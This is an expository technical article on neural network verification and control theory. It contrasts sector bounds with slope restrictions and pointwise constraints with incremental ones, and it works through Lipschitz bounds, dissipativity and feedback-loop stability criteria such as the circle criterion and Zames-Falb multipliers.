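# Constraints on one input and constraints on pairs of inputs in neural network verification

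## Properties of one input and properties of two

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network has a stated property for every input in some set. For example, an engineer may want a proof that a controller never commands a steering angle beyond certain limits, or that no small change to a photograph alters the label a classifier gives it. The set of inputs is usually infinite, so testing cannot cover it, and the proof has to be based on the structure of the network.

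The standard case is the feedforward network, which computes its output f(x) layer by layer:

z₀ = x,  zₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖzₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, m − 1,  f(x) = Wₘzₘ + bₘ.

Training fixes the weight matrices Wₖ and the bias vectors bₖ. The activation function φ is a nonlinear scalar function that the network applies to each entry of a vector separately. Each such entry is a neuron. Common choices of φ are ReLU, which is max(0, x), the hyperbolic tangent tanh, and the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The rest of the formula is linear apart from the added constants, so the difficulty of a proof comes from φ.

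Exact methods exist for ReLU networks, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the size of the network. To reduce computation, *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) replaces the activation functions with inequalities that they satisfy. The relaxed network allows every behaviour of the original and more, so any property proved for it also holds for the original. The method can raise false alarms, because a proof may fail on behaviour that only the relaxed network has. Whether a proof succeeds therefore depends heavily on which inequalities are kept.

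### Sector bounds, slope restrictions and the algebra they share

A sector bound [α, β] on φ is the inequality

(φ(x) − αx)(βx − φ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x.

A sector bound [α, β] means that the graph of the activation function φ lies between two lines through the origin with slopes α and β. ReLU has the sector bound [0, 1], and its graph follows the edges of that sector, y = 0 for negative x and y = x for positive x.

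A slope restriction [α, β] concerns two points of the graph at a time. Every chord must have a slope between α and β:

α ≤ (φ(x) − φ(y)) / (x − y) ≤ β for all x ≠ y.

ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid all have the slope restriction [0, 1]. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (2022) gives the sigmoid the tighter interval [0, 0.25], since its slope never exceeds 1/4. Some papers define slope restriction with a derivative. Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, require α ≤ φ′(x) ≤ β almost everywhere, which is equivalent for a continuous, piecewise smooth function. This condition still compares pairs of inputs, even though it is written in terms of a single x, because a derivative is a limit of slopes between two points.

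Multiplying the chord condition by (x − y)² turns it into

(Δφ − αΔx)(βΔx − Δφ) ≥ 0, with Δx = x − y and Δφ = φ(x) − φ(y).

This is the sector inequality with differences in place of values. If φ(0) = 0, setting y = 0 recovers the sector bound from the slope restriction. A sector bound does not imply a slope restriction. As Fazlyab and colleagues note, it doesn't limit the slope, so a graph can zigzag between the two lines arbitrarily steeply.

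Both inequalities are quadratic constraints, statements that a quadratic form in a function's inputs and outputs is never negative. For a whole layer one adds up the constraints of its neurons with nonnegative weights, and the matrix of the resulting quadratic form is the multiplier. *LipKernel* (2024), for example, combines the slope restrictions [0, 1] of a layer with inputs uᵢ and outputs yᵢ into a single constraint, which written out is

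2 Σᵢ λᵢ Δyᵢ(Δuᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≥ 0, with every λᵢ > 0.

This constraint is incremental because its differences are between two inputs to the layer. Removing the Δ's gives a pointwise constraint, the sum of the neurons' sector bounds.

A pointwise constraint must account for the biases, and Fazlyab and colleagues include a constant 1 alongside x and φ(x) in their quadratic forms partly for that purpose. The biases cancel when two pre-activations are subtracted, because (Wx + b) − (Wy + b) = W(x − y). An incremental constraint that holds for all pairs therefore does not depend on where on the graph of φ a neuron is operating.

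Two points on the graph of φ can come from a single input to the network. When the network is given one input, two neurons i and j with the same activation function φ receive values xᵢ and xⱼ. The points (xᵢ, φ(xᵢ)) and (xⱼ, φ(xⱼ)) lie on the same graph, so the slope restriction applies to the chord between them. With n such neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 of these constraints, one for each pair. Although they use the slope restriction, they are pointwise constraints on the network because they involve only one input. A multiplier with terms that compare different neurons in this way is a coupling multiplier.

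The S-procedure derives a conclusion from the constraints by writing the quadratic inequality to be proved as a nonnegative combination of others known to hold. *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability* (Scholl, 2026) gives the case of a single known constraint. Let M and Q be symmetric matrices. If Q − τM is positive semidefinite for some τ ≥ 0, meaning vᵀ(Q − τM)v ≥ 0 for every vector v, then vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every v with vᵀMv ≥ 0. The converse also holds if some v makes vᵀMv strictly positive.

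One neuron is enough to see it work. Let y = φ(x), where φ has the sector bound [0, 1], so that y(x − y) ≥ 0. What is the smallest c for which this guarantees y² ≤ cx²? The S-procedure asks for a τ ≥ 0 such that

cx² − y² − τy(x − y) ≥ 0 for all numbers x and y.

The matrix of this form has the rows (c, −τ/2) and (−τ/2, τ − 1). It is positive semidefinite when its diagonal entries are nonnegative and c(τ − 1) ≥ τ²/4. The smallest c that allows this is 1, at τ = 2, and the proof then fits on a line:

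x² − y² = (x − y)² + 2y(x − y) ≥ 0.

So |φ(x)| ≤ |x|. The entries of the matrix depend linearly on the unknowns c and τ, which makes the condition a linear matrix inequality (LMI), and minimizing c subject to it is a semidefinite program. The same principle applies to real networks, where the matrix is larger and there are usually more unknown weights.

The same algebra applies if x and y in this example are read as differences, Δx between two inputs and Δy between the two outputs. The premise becomes Δy(Δx − Δy) ≥ 0, which is the slope restriction, and the conclusion becomes the much stronger |φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)| ≤ |x₁ − x₂|. A zigzag function inside the sector satisfies the original premise but violates the new one. The matrices are the same under both readings, so a solver cannot detect that the new premise is false for such a function and will certify a false bound from it.

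### Sorting properties by their counterexamples

The Lipschitz constant of f is the smallest L with ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all pairs x, y. It measures how strongly the output can react to a change of the input. One input x with f(x) outside a set S refutes the claim that all outputs lie in S, and a single run of the network confirms this. Refuting the claim that the Lipschitz constant is at most L takes a pair x, y with ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ > L‖x − y‖. A single input is not enough because, whatever value f takes at x, the constant function with that value has Lipschitz constant 0. Therefore no condition on one input at a time can be equivalent to a Lipschitz bound. Such a condition would have to allow every constant function, hence every value at every input, and so it would allow every function.

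Computer scientists met this distinction in the study of security policies. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, separate trace properties, which one can judge on each execution of a program by itself, from hyperproperties, which relate several executions. Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, apply the terms to networks, where an execution is one pass from input to output, and give a Lipschitz bound as an example of a hyperproperty. (A pair is also one input of a network made of two copies, and verifiers exploit this; the sorting here concerns the original network.)

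| Property | Statement | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the reachable set | f(x) lies in the computed set R for every allowed input x | one input |
| Safety | the output, or the state of a feedback loop, never leaves the prescribed safe set | one input or one trajectory |
| Robustness around a fixed input x₀ | every x within distance ε of x₀ has the same class as x₀ | one input |
| Lipschitz bound | ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y | a pair of inputs |
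| Global robustness | ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ δ whenever ‖x − y‖ ≤ ε | a pair of inputs |
| Stability of one equilibrium x* | every trajectory that starts in a given region tends to x* | one trajectory |
| Incremental stability | any two trajectories under the same driving input approach each other | a pair of trajectories |

Robustness around a fixed input x₀ is a property of one input, though it is often mistaken for a comparison of two because it requires the perturbed image to get the same label as the original. Running the network once on x₀ gives the class i*, and the property then requires the score of i* to stay at least as high as every other score. Fazlyab and colleagues write this as the inclusion of the output set in a polytope, a region with flat faces. Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, point out that since the correct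 class is known, running the network once on a candidate counterexample x′ is enough to decide whether x′ violates the property. A numerical version such as ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ also constrains only one input, because f(x₀) is a known vector.

When x₀ may vary, its class is no longer known in advance. Global robustness matters wherever a network has to behave consistently over a whole region. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, give the example of a controller for adaptive cruise control, whose commands should not change drastically between similar traffic situations. Their definition lets both inputs range over a box and limits the change of one output, as in the table. For classifiers, the obvious definition, that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, is too strict. Boetius and Leue observe that the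 network would have to give every input the same class, because one can cross the input space in steps shorter than ε. Athavale and colleagues avoid this by requiring equal classes only when the network's confidence on at least one of the two inputs is above some threshold, so the network can still change its answer near a decision boundary if its confidence there is low.

Checking robustness around a finite list of fixed inputs covers only the neighbourhoods of those inputs, so it does not by itself prove global robustness. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024) reports that tools that sample inputs and analyse each neighbourhood scale better than exact ones, but compute only probabilistic global bounds. Most verification work has nonetheless focused on properties of one execution. *SMiLE* (2025) describes methods for global relational properties as a recent development,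 and Fukuda and colleagues still call the verification of such properties "much underexplored" in 2026.

The last two rows of the table repeat the pattern for systems that evolve in time, such as a vehicle controlled by a network. An equilibrium x* is a state in which the system stays put. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, write its stability as a quadratic inequality in x − x* and f(x) − f(x*). They treat this condition and the Lipschitz bound as instances of one general inequality on differences. The two have the same form but must hold over different sets, since both points range over a region in the Lipschitz bound, while one of them is always x* in the stability condition. Like x₀ in robustness, x* is a fixed reference, and one trajectory that fails to approach it refutes the claim.

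### Range, sensitivity and the one-way link

The range of a function does not determine its sensitivity. On the real line, sin(x) and sin(1000x) both have the range [−1, 1]. Their derivatives are cos(x) and 1000 cos(1000x), so their Lipschitz constants are 1 and 1000. Increasing x from 0 to π/2000, or about 0.0016, raises sin(1000x) from 0 to 1 but raises sin(x) only to about 0.0016. Even a method that computes the set of outputs exactly, and nothing else, returns the same answer for both functions.

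If a function's outputs all lie between −1 and 1, any two of them differ by at most 2. So sin(1000x) is globally robust with δ = 2 for every ε. But this limit is the same however close the inputs are, whereas a Lipschitz bound limits the difference in proportion to the distance between the inputs.

A Lipschitz bound does not determine the range either, since adding a million to f leaves every difference alone. One evaluation supplies what is missing. Suppose that L bounds the Lipschitz constant of f and that somebody has computed f(x₀). Setting y = x₀ in the Lipschitz inequality gives, for every x within distance r of x₀,

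‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖x − x₀‖ ≤ Lr.

All outputs from that ball of inputs lie within distance Lr of a known point. Fixing one member of the pair turns a statement about pairs into a statement about single inputs.

Hashemi and colleagues use this step to certify classifiers. The class changes only if the output vector crosses a plane on which the highest score equals another score. The distance ρ from f(x₀) to the nearest such plane is the gap between the two highest scores divided by √2. The output can move that far only if the input moves by at least ρ/L, so no perturbation smaller than ρ/L changes the class. With scores of 5, 2 and 1 and a Lipschitz bound L of 10, ρ is 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 and the certified radius is about 0.21. L must be valid on the whole ball around x₀ that is being certified. If it is valid everywhere, it can be computed once and used for every input, and each further certificate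 requires only one run of the network. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, describe this independence from the test data as the advantage of a Lipschitz bound over an analysis around one point.

The output bound obtained this way can be very loose. For sin(1000x) around x₀ = 0 with r = 1, it gives the interval from −1000 to 1000, although the outputs all lie between −1 and 1.

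## When a slope restriction gives a sector bound

Setting y = 0 in the chord inequality turns a slope restriction [α, β] into the sector bound [α, β] if φ(0) = 0. For a general φ the same step gives

(φ(x) − φ(0) − αx)(βx − φ(x) + φ(0)) ≥ 0 for every x.

*Robust error bounds for quantised and pruned neural networks* (2020) assumes φ(0) = 0 from the start, so it can state without further conditions that a slope restriction implies a sector bound.

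The implication fails without the assumption that φ(0) = 0. At x = 0 the sector inequality becomes −φ(0)² ≥ 0 for any α and β, so a function with φ(0) ≠ 0 has no sector bound. For example, the sigmoid has slopes in [0, 1/4], but its value at 0 is 1/2, so the ratio of output to input grows without limit as x approaches 0 from above. A function with the slope restriction [α, β] therefore has the sector bound [α, β] exactly when φ(0) = 0.

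The repair is easy. The function σ(x) − 1/2, where σ is the sigmoid, has the same slopes as σ and passes through the origin, so it has the sector bound [0, 1/4]. The missing constant can go into the next bias vector:

Wσ(v) + b = W(σ(v) − ½𝟏) + (b + ½W𝟏),

where 𝟏 is the vector of ones. The network computes the same function as before.

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, list φ(0) = 0 as a separate hypothesis next to the slope restriction [0, 1]. Their constraints on neurons with inputs vᵢ and outputs wᵢ show where it matters. For one neuron the constraint is w(v − w) ≥ 0, which is the sector bound. For two neurons the family also contains

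(w₁ − w₂)((v₁ − w₁) − (v₂ − w₂)) ≥ 0,

which is the slope restriction on the chord between them. Adding a constant to φ leaves this two-neuron inequality unchanged, because the constant cancels, but it breaks the one-neuron inequality.

### Offset sectors

A feedback loop with biases in its controller usually doesn't come to rest with every neuron at zero, so lines through the origin are a poor reference for it. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, start from the equilibrium of the loop and run it through the network, which gives the resting input x* of each neuron. They then bound the activation function by two lines through (x*, φ(x*)):

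(Δφ − αΔx)(βΔx − Δφ) ≥ 0 for every x, with Δx = x − x* and Δφ = φ(x) − φ(x*).

The offset sector [α, β] about x* is the chord inequality with one end of the chord fixed at x*. A sector bound is the special case where that end is at the origin.

More generally, φ has the slope restriction [α, β] if and only if it lies in the offset sector [α, β] about every point of its graph. For x ≠ x*, dividing the offset sector inequality by the positive number (x − x*)² gives (s − α)(β − s) ≥ 0, where s is the slope of the chord between the points at x and x*. Since α ≤ β, this holds exactly when α ≤ s ≤ β. When x = x*, both sides of the original inequality are zero, so it holds automatically. Every chord of the graph corresponds to some pair x ≠ x*, so the inequality holds for all x and x* exactly when every chord has a slope in [α, β].

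The proof requires a single interval [α, β] that works for every reference point x*. If the interval changes with the reference point, the resulting slope restriction ranges from the lowest α to the highest β over all reference points. An offset sector about a single point does not bound the slopes of chords that miss that point.

This matters when the steady state changes. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) compares each neuron's input at time k with its steady-state input, which depends on the set point. An interval fitted to one steady state may be wrong for the next. The paper uses the slope restriction, which is valid for all of them.

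### Functions in the sector with unbounded slope

Consider φ(x) = x(1 + sin ωx)/2 with ω > 0. The ratio φ(x)/x is (1 + sin ωx)/2, which always lies between 0 and 1, so φ has the sector bound [0, 1]. Its derivative is

φ′(x) = (1 + sin ωx)/2 + (ωx cos ωx)/2.

At x = 2πn/ω the slope is 1/2 + πn, which grows without limit as n increases. On a bounded interval the maximum slope is finite, but increasing ω can make it arbitrarily large. With ω = 100, raising the input from 0.927 to 0.958 raises the output from 0 to 0.958, which is about 30 times the change in the input.

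A function in the sector [0, 1] can be discontinuous. Let h(x) = 0 for |x| < 1 and h(x) = x otherwise. Then h(x)(x − h(x)) = 0 for every x, so h satisfies the sector inequality with equality everywhere. But h jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. ReLU satisfies the same equation at every x, but the differences between two of its inputs and between the corresponding outputs need not satisfy it.

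The same function shows why the derivative version of slope restriction must require continuity. The derivative of h is 0 or 1 everywhere except at the two jumps, so h satisfies 0 ≤ h′(x) ≤ 1 almost everywhere. Shah and Cortés state their definition for piecewise smooth functions, so it admits h unless "piecewise smooth" includes continuity. The chord definition excludes h either way.

### A false Lipschitz bound for tanh

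Nobody would choose a zigzag or a jump as an activation function, but confusing the two kinds of constraint can also produce a wrong number for tanh, through a step that is correct in its original setting.

Yin and colleagues observe that tanh lies in the offset sector [0, 1] about every point of its graph, and that the upper bound can be made tighter when the reference point is fixed. Take x* = 2, where tanh x* ≈ 0.964. Every chord from this point has a positive slope, and the slopes tend to 0 as the other end moves far away. The steepest chord touches the graph near x = −0.77, where tanh is about −0.647, and its slope is

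(0.964 + 0.647)/2.77 ≈ 0.582.

So tanh lies in the offset sector [0, 0.582] about x* = 2, for every x and not just for x near 2.

Suppose someone enters β = 0.582 as the upper slope in a program that computes Lipschitz bounds. For networks with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues give a matrix inequality that proves the bound √ρ when φ has the slope restriction [α, β]. For the one-neuron network f(x) = tanh x with α = 0, the inequality requires the matrix with rows (−ρ, βT) and (βT, 1 − 2T) to be negative semidefinite for some T ≥ 0. This holds exactly when T > 1/2 and ρ(2T − 1) ≥ β²T². The smallest possible ρ is β², at T = 1, so the program returns β = 0.582 as the bound.

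With β = 1, the program returns 1, the true Lipschitz constant of tanh. With β = 0.582, it returns 0.582, which is too small because the slope of tanh at 0 is 1. This bound would imply that inputs within 0.5 of zero produce outputs within 0.291 of zero, but tanh 0.5 is 0.462. The matrix inequality is satisfied, but the constraint it assumes, with β = 0.582, holds only for pairs that include x* = 2.

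What the offset sector does prove is that |tanh x − tanh 2| ≤ 0.582 |x − 2| for every x, and this is useful for stability. The system

x(k + 1) = 1.6 tanh(x(k)) + 0.4576

has an equilibrium at 2. In each step the distance to 2 shrinks at least by the factor 1.6 × 0.582 ≈ 0.93, so every trajectory tends to 2. The interval [0, 1] would give the factor 1.6 and prove nothing, so the tighter bound is worth having.

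A stability proof that uses the tighter bound doesn't establish incremental stability, and this system is not incrementally stable. Adding the constant input −0.4576 cancels the bias and leaves x(k + 1) = 1.6 tanh(x(k)). A trajectory that starts at 0.1 then tends to about 1.425, while one that starts at −0.1 tends to about −1.425, even though both have the same input. Yin and colleagues claim only that the equilibrium is stable and that trajectories starting in a given region converge to it, so their theorem can validly use the tighter bound.

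### One equilibrium, every equilibrium, every trajectory

The same quadratic inequality has appeared with three sets of pairs: all x against the origin, all x against one x*, and all x against all y. A larger set of pairs gives a stronger condition. For systems that evolve in time, another natural set lies between the last two and pairs every trajectory with every equilibrium.

The relevant notion is dissipativity, a form of energy accounting. A system with state x, input u and output y is dissipative if there is a storage function V ≥ 0, which is zero at the equilibrium, such that

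dV/dt ≤ w(u, y)

along every trajectory. The function w is the supply rate. With w = uᵀy the property is passivity, and w = γ²‖u‖² − ‖y‖² limits the gain from input to output to γ. A sector bound is the version for a function without a state, where there is nothing to store and the inequality becomes w ≥ 0.

Classical dissipativity measures u, x and y from one equilibrium, usually the origin. A proof at one equilibrium need not carry over to the next, as Simpson-Porco (2017), in *Equilibrium-Independent Dissipativity with Quadratic Supply Rates*, shows with a second-order system that one can read as a damped mass on a spring:

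ẋ₁ = x₂,  ẋ₂ = −U′(x₁) − x₂ + u,  y = x₂.

U is the energy in the spring, a strictly convex function with U′(0) = 0. The total energy V = ½x₂² + U(x₁) − U(0) satisfies dV/dt = yu − y². A constant force ū moves the resting position to the point x̄₁ where U′(x̄₁) = ū, and the corresponding inequality at x̄₁ has y(u − ū) − y² on the right. Subtracting a constant from V so that it is zero at the new resting position does not change its derivative, so the term −ūy is still missing.

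Simpson-Porco's remedy is to subtract the tangent of V as well as its value:

V(x) − V(x̄) − ∇V(x̄)ᵀ(x − x̄).

Since V is convex, its graph lies above its tangents, so the new function is nonnegative. The tangent contributes the term −U′(x̄₁)(x₁ − x̄₁), whose derivative is −ūy. The construction works for every x̄₁, so the system has the same passivity property about all its equilibria.

This property is called equilibrium-independent dissipativity. The dissipation inequality holds between any trajectory and any equilibrium that a constant input can produce. The storage function may depend on the equilibrium, but the supply rate may not. Hines, Arcak and Packard (2011) introduced the version for passivity in *Equilibrium-independent passivity*. Bürger, Zelazo and Allgöwer (2013) explain in *Duality and Network Theory in Passivity-based Cooperative Control* that it is useful because one can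 prove that a network of systems converges without first computing where. They also widened the original definition to allow systems whose equilibrium output is not a function of their constant input, such as integrators. An integrator ẋ = u is in equilibrium at every state when u = 0 and has no equilibrium under any other constant input.

Incremental dissipativity requires the inequality to hold between any two trajectories, which is a stronger condition than requiring it about each resting position. If the spring has U′(x) = x + x³, it stiffens as it stretches and the system is a Duffing oscillator. Every constant force brings this oscillator to a single resting position, and the inequality holds about each of these positions. But under a strong periodic force, the oscillator can settle into either of two oscillations depending on where it starts, so two trajectories under the same force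 may never approach each other.

| Pairs on which the inequality must hold | For an activation function | For a dynamical system |
|---|---|---|
| all x against the origin | sector bound | classical dissipativity |
| all x against one x* | offset sector about x* | dissipativity about one chosen equilibrium |
| all x against every equilibrium | slope restriction | equilibrium-independent dissipativity |
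| all x against all y | slope restriction | incremental dissipativity |

The last two rows agree for an activation function because a static function maps a constant input to a constant output, so every point of its graph is an equilibrium. Simpson-Porco's definition for static functions is therefore an inequality over all pairs. In a dynamical system, most states may not be equilibria, and the two rows differ.

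The terminology is inconsistent. *Equilibrium-Independent Control of Continuous-Time Nonlinear Systems via the LPV Framework* (2023) calls the equilibrium-independent notion "universal shifted dissipativity" and notes that others have called it constant incremental dissipativity, although this notion does not compare arbitrary trajectories. *Convex Equilibrium-Free Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems* (2024) defines both the universal shifted and incremental versions. With the same supply rate, the universal shifted version bounds the gain from equilibria to trajectories, and the incremental version bounds the gain between any two trajectories.

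Incremental dissipativity is the stronger condition, but its requirements on subsystems may limit its use in power systems, according to *Compositional and Equilibrium-Free Stability Certification for Power Systems* (2025). The equilibrium-independent version can also be difficult to use there, since the set of all equilibria can be hard to characterize.

Comparing a trajectory with every equilibrium gives an incremental constraint between pairs of equilibria. Suppose the trajectory stays at a second equilibrium, with input ũ and output ỹ. Its storage is then constant, and the dissipation inequality reduces to w(ũ − ū, ỹ − ȳ) ≥ 0. For the gain supply rate, this means ‖ỹ − ȳ‖ ≤ γ‖ũ − ū‖, so the steady output is a γ-Lipschitz function of the constant input, even if time-varying inputs can drive two trajectories apart.

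Constraints on pairs of inputs also help prove that an equilibrium exists. The classical theory of feedback loops with a sector-bounded nonlinearity assumes that the nonlinearity is zero at zero and that the loop has an equilibrium at the origin. Scholl makes the same assumptions. Simpson-Porco replaces the sector bound with an inequality over all pairs of inputs. This inequality and an equilibrium-independent condition on the rest of the loop together imply that the loop has exactly one equilibrium, which is asymptotically stable.

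A slope restriction can guarantee that a loop has exactly one resting point for every bias, but a sector bound cannot. The resting points of a simple loop with bias d are the solutions of x = 0.9φ(x) + d. If φ has the sector bound [0, 1] and d = 0, the only solution is x = 0. But if d = 1 and φ is the zigzag function above with ω = 100, the right side repeatedly crosses x between x = 1 and x = 10, and the equation has more than 280 solutions. If φ has the slope restriction [0, 1], the function x − 0.9φ(x) has slopes of at least 0.1, so it takes every value exactly once and each d gives one resting point.

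### Why the two are easily confused

For ReLU and tanh, the sector bound and the slope restriction are the same interval, [0, 1]. For leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a number a between 0 and 1, both are [a, 1]. A proof that uses the sector bound where it needs the slope restriction therefore still gives the right number for these functions, and testing it on ordinary networks will not expose the mistake.

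Some papers describe slope restriction in terms that a reader could mistake for a sector bound. Fazlyab and colleagues write "slope-restricted in the sector [α, β]" in their theorems on Lipschitz bounds, and *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* describes slope restriction as "an incremental sector condition". Both phrases refer to chords. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (2022) distinguishes the two properties more explicitly. It lists them separately, uses different letters for their upper limits, and requires the sector inequality for all inputs but the slope inequality for all pairs of inputs.

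Some other widely used activation functions have a slope interval that differs from their sector interval. GELU, which many language models use, multiplies x by the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. The ratio φ(x)/x is that probability, so GELU has the sector bound [0, 1], but its slopes range from about −0.129 to 1.129. SiLU, which is x times the sigmoid, also has the sector bound [0, 1], with slopes from about −0.100 to 1.100. Both functions decrease over part of the negative axis, so they are counterexamples to the claim by Fazlyab and colleagues that all activation functions used in deep learning have a slope restriction with α ≥ 0. Both satisfy the definition if α may be negative.

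If a Lipschitz computation uses the sector interval in place of the slope interval, any error is unsafe, because the resulting bound can be too small but never too large. When φ(0) = 0, the lines from the origin to points of the graph are chords, so the tightest sector interval lies inside the tightest slope interval. For one GELU neuron with weight 1, the sector interval gives a bound of 1, while the correct bound is 1.129. The error can compound with depth. For example, a network can have twelve layers of one GELU neuron each, with all weights equal to 1 and biases chosen so that some input puts every neuron at its steepest point, x = √2. The slope of the network at that input is 1.129¹² ≈ 4.3, but the sector interval still gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.

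## Feedback loops since the 1960s: bounded response without continuity

Control engineers had to distinguish constraints at one input from constraints on pairs of inputs decades before anyone verified a neural network. They studied a feedback loop in which a linear dynamical system and a nonlinear function φ, such as a saturating valve, each take the other's output as input. This loop is called a Lur'e system (also spelled Lurye or Lurie). Engineers often know only a sector bound or a slope restriction for φ, and want a proof that holds for every function satisfying it.

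In *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966), Zames looked for conditions under which a feedback loop is both bounded and continuous. A loop is bounded if its output is at most a fixed multiple of its input, and continuous if a small change in the input causes only a small change in the output. Zames wanted continuity because outputs must not be "critically sensitive to small changes in inputs", such as those caused by noise (quoted in Heath, Das and Carrasco, 2025, *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities*).

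The inputs and outputs of a loop are signals, which are functions of time. The size of a signal u is ‖u‖ = (∫ u(t)² dt)^½, or the square root of Σ u(k)² if time runs in steps. Let H(u) be the loop's output when its input is u. The gain of H is the smallest h with

‖H(u)‖ ≤ h‖u‖ for every u of finite size,

and its incremental gain is the smallest h with

‖H(u₁) − H(u₂)‖ ≤ h‖u₁ − u₂‖ for every pair u₁, u₂.

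The second definition measures both sides up to an arbitrary time T, so u₁ and u₂ may be signals that never die out. The incremental gain is the Lipschitz constant of the loop, with signals in place of vectors. If H is linear, H(u₁) − H(u₂) = H(u₁ − u₂), so the two gains are equal and an engineer used to linear systems has no reason to distinguish them.

Zames proved separate results for boundedness and continuity in nonlinear loops. The simplest is that a loop is bounded if the gain around it is less than one. This theorem and his two other main theorems each have a counterpart for continuity.

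### A loop with gain 10 and two resting points

The loop x(k + 1) = g(x(k)) + d(k) has input d and state x. Let g be 0 for |x| ≤ 1 and 0.9x for |x| ≥ 1.1, with a steep ramp in between on each side. On the positive side the ramp is 9.9(x − 1). This function has the sector bound [0, 0.9].

If the loop starts at x(0) = 0, the sector bound gives |x(k + 1)| ≤ 0.9|x(k)| + |d(k)| at every step. By the triangle inequality for signals,

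‖x‖ ≤ 0.9‖x‖ + ‖d‖, and hence ‖x‖ ≤ 10‖d‖.

The gain is therefore at most 10. But with the constant input d = 0.5, the loop has two stable resting points, x = 0.5, where g is 0, and x = 5, where g is 4.5. A third resting point, at about 1.056 on the ramp, is unstable and separates the starting points that lead to 0.5 from those that lead to 5.

Two almost identical inputs can take the loop to very different states. If one input is 1.056 in the first step and the other is 1.057, and both are 0.5 from then on, the first takes the loop to 0.5 and the second takes it to 5. After T steps, the difference between the inputs still has size 0.001, while the difference between the outputs has size roughly 4.5√T, so the incremental gain is infinite. This is consistent with the gain of 10, since a state of 5 is exactly ten times the input of 0.5.

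If g has the slope restriction [0, 0.9], two trajectories with states x₁, x₂ and inputs d₁, d₂ satisfy

|x₁(k + 1) − x₂(k + 1)| ≤ 0.9|x₁(k) − x₂(k)| + |d₁(k) − d₂(k)|.

This is the earlier inequality with values replaced by differences, and the same argument gives an incremental gain of at most 10. If two trajectories receive equal inputs, the distance between them shrinks by at least a tenth at every step. With a constant input, every trajectory therefore converges to the loop's single resting point.

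### The circle criterion and the subtraction test

The best-known test for larger Lur'e systems is the circle criterion. Let G be a stable linear system, r an external input, v the input of φ and w its output, and let the loop be

w = φ(v),  v = r − Gw.

Suppose φ has the sector bound [0, β], so that w(v − w/β) ≥ 0 at every instant. Substituting for v and integrating over time gives

∫ w(Gw + w/β) dt ≤ ∫ wr dt ≤ ‖w‖ ‖r‖.

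The complex number G(jω) describes how G scales and shifts a sine wave of frequency ω. If the real part of G(jω) + 1/β is at least some ε > 0 at every frequency, the left side is at least ε‖w‖², and therefore

‖w‖ ≤ ‖r‖/ε.

(A full proof first cuts the signals off at a time T so that the integrals are finite.) The condition keeps the curve of G(jω) to the right of the vertical line through −1/β in the complex plane. For a sector [α, β] with α > 0, the line becomes a circle. Zames (1966), *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems. II*, treats circles and sector bounds.

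The condition on G also has the form of a linear matrix inequality. Write the linear system as dx/dt = Ax − Bw, v = Cx + r. A result known as the KYP lemma, after Kalman, Yakubovich and Popov, turns the condition at every frequency into the search for one symmetric matrix P that makes the matrix with rows

(AᵀP + PA, Cᵀ − PB) and (C − BᵀP, −2/β)

negative definite. When r = 0, this matrix inequality says that, for V(x) = xᵀPx,

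dV/dt + 2w(v − w/β) < 0 unless x and w are both zero.

The sector bound makes the second term nonnegative, so V decreases and the state tends to zero. This argument is the S-procedure, with V as the stored energy.

Now take two trajectories with the same input r and subtract them. The linear equations keep their form,

d(Δx)/dt = AΔx − BΔw,  Δv = CΔx,

and the input and any constant biases cancel. The matrices A, B and C have not changed, so the same P still works. If φ has the slope restriction [0, β], then Δw(Δv − Δw/β) ≥ 0, and V(Δx) decreases until the trajectories meet. With different inputs, subtracting in the integral proof gives ‖Δw‖ ≤ ‖Δr‖/ε. The same ε bounds the gain and the incremental gain.

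This subtraction can test any stability proof of this type. The linear equations always hold for differences, so the proof also establishes incremental stability if every constraint it assumes about φ holds for differences too. The circle criterion meets this condition when φ is slope-restricted. According to Heath and colleagues, Brockett wrote in 1966 that the criterion can guarantee "the existence of unique steady-state oscillations" in forced loops.

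### Multipliers that compare a signal with its past

The circle criterion often fails to prove that a stable loop is stable. Turner (2021) explains in *Zames-Falb Multipliers* that results based on a sector bound are conservative because they have to hold for every function in the sector. A slope restriction excludes many of those functions, but the circle criterion uses the restriction only through the product w(v − w/β) at a single instant.

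O'Shea found a way to use more of it. Turner, Carrasco and Heath (2016), in *Zames-Falb multipliers for absolute stability*, date the proposal to 1966. Zames and Falb later worked out the mathematics, and the resulting O'Shea-Zames-Falb multipliers are linear filters of the form

(Mv)(t) = v(t) − ∫ h(τ)v(t − τ) dτ, with h(τ) ≥ 0 and ∫ h(τ) dτ < 1.

The filter M subtracts delayed copies of a signal from the signal itself. The delay τ may also be negative, so that M uses future values of the signal, because M appears only in the proof and nobody has to build it.

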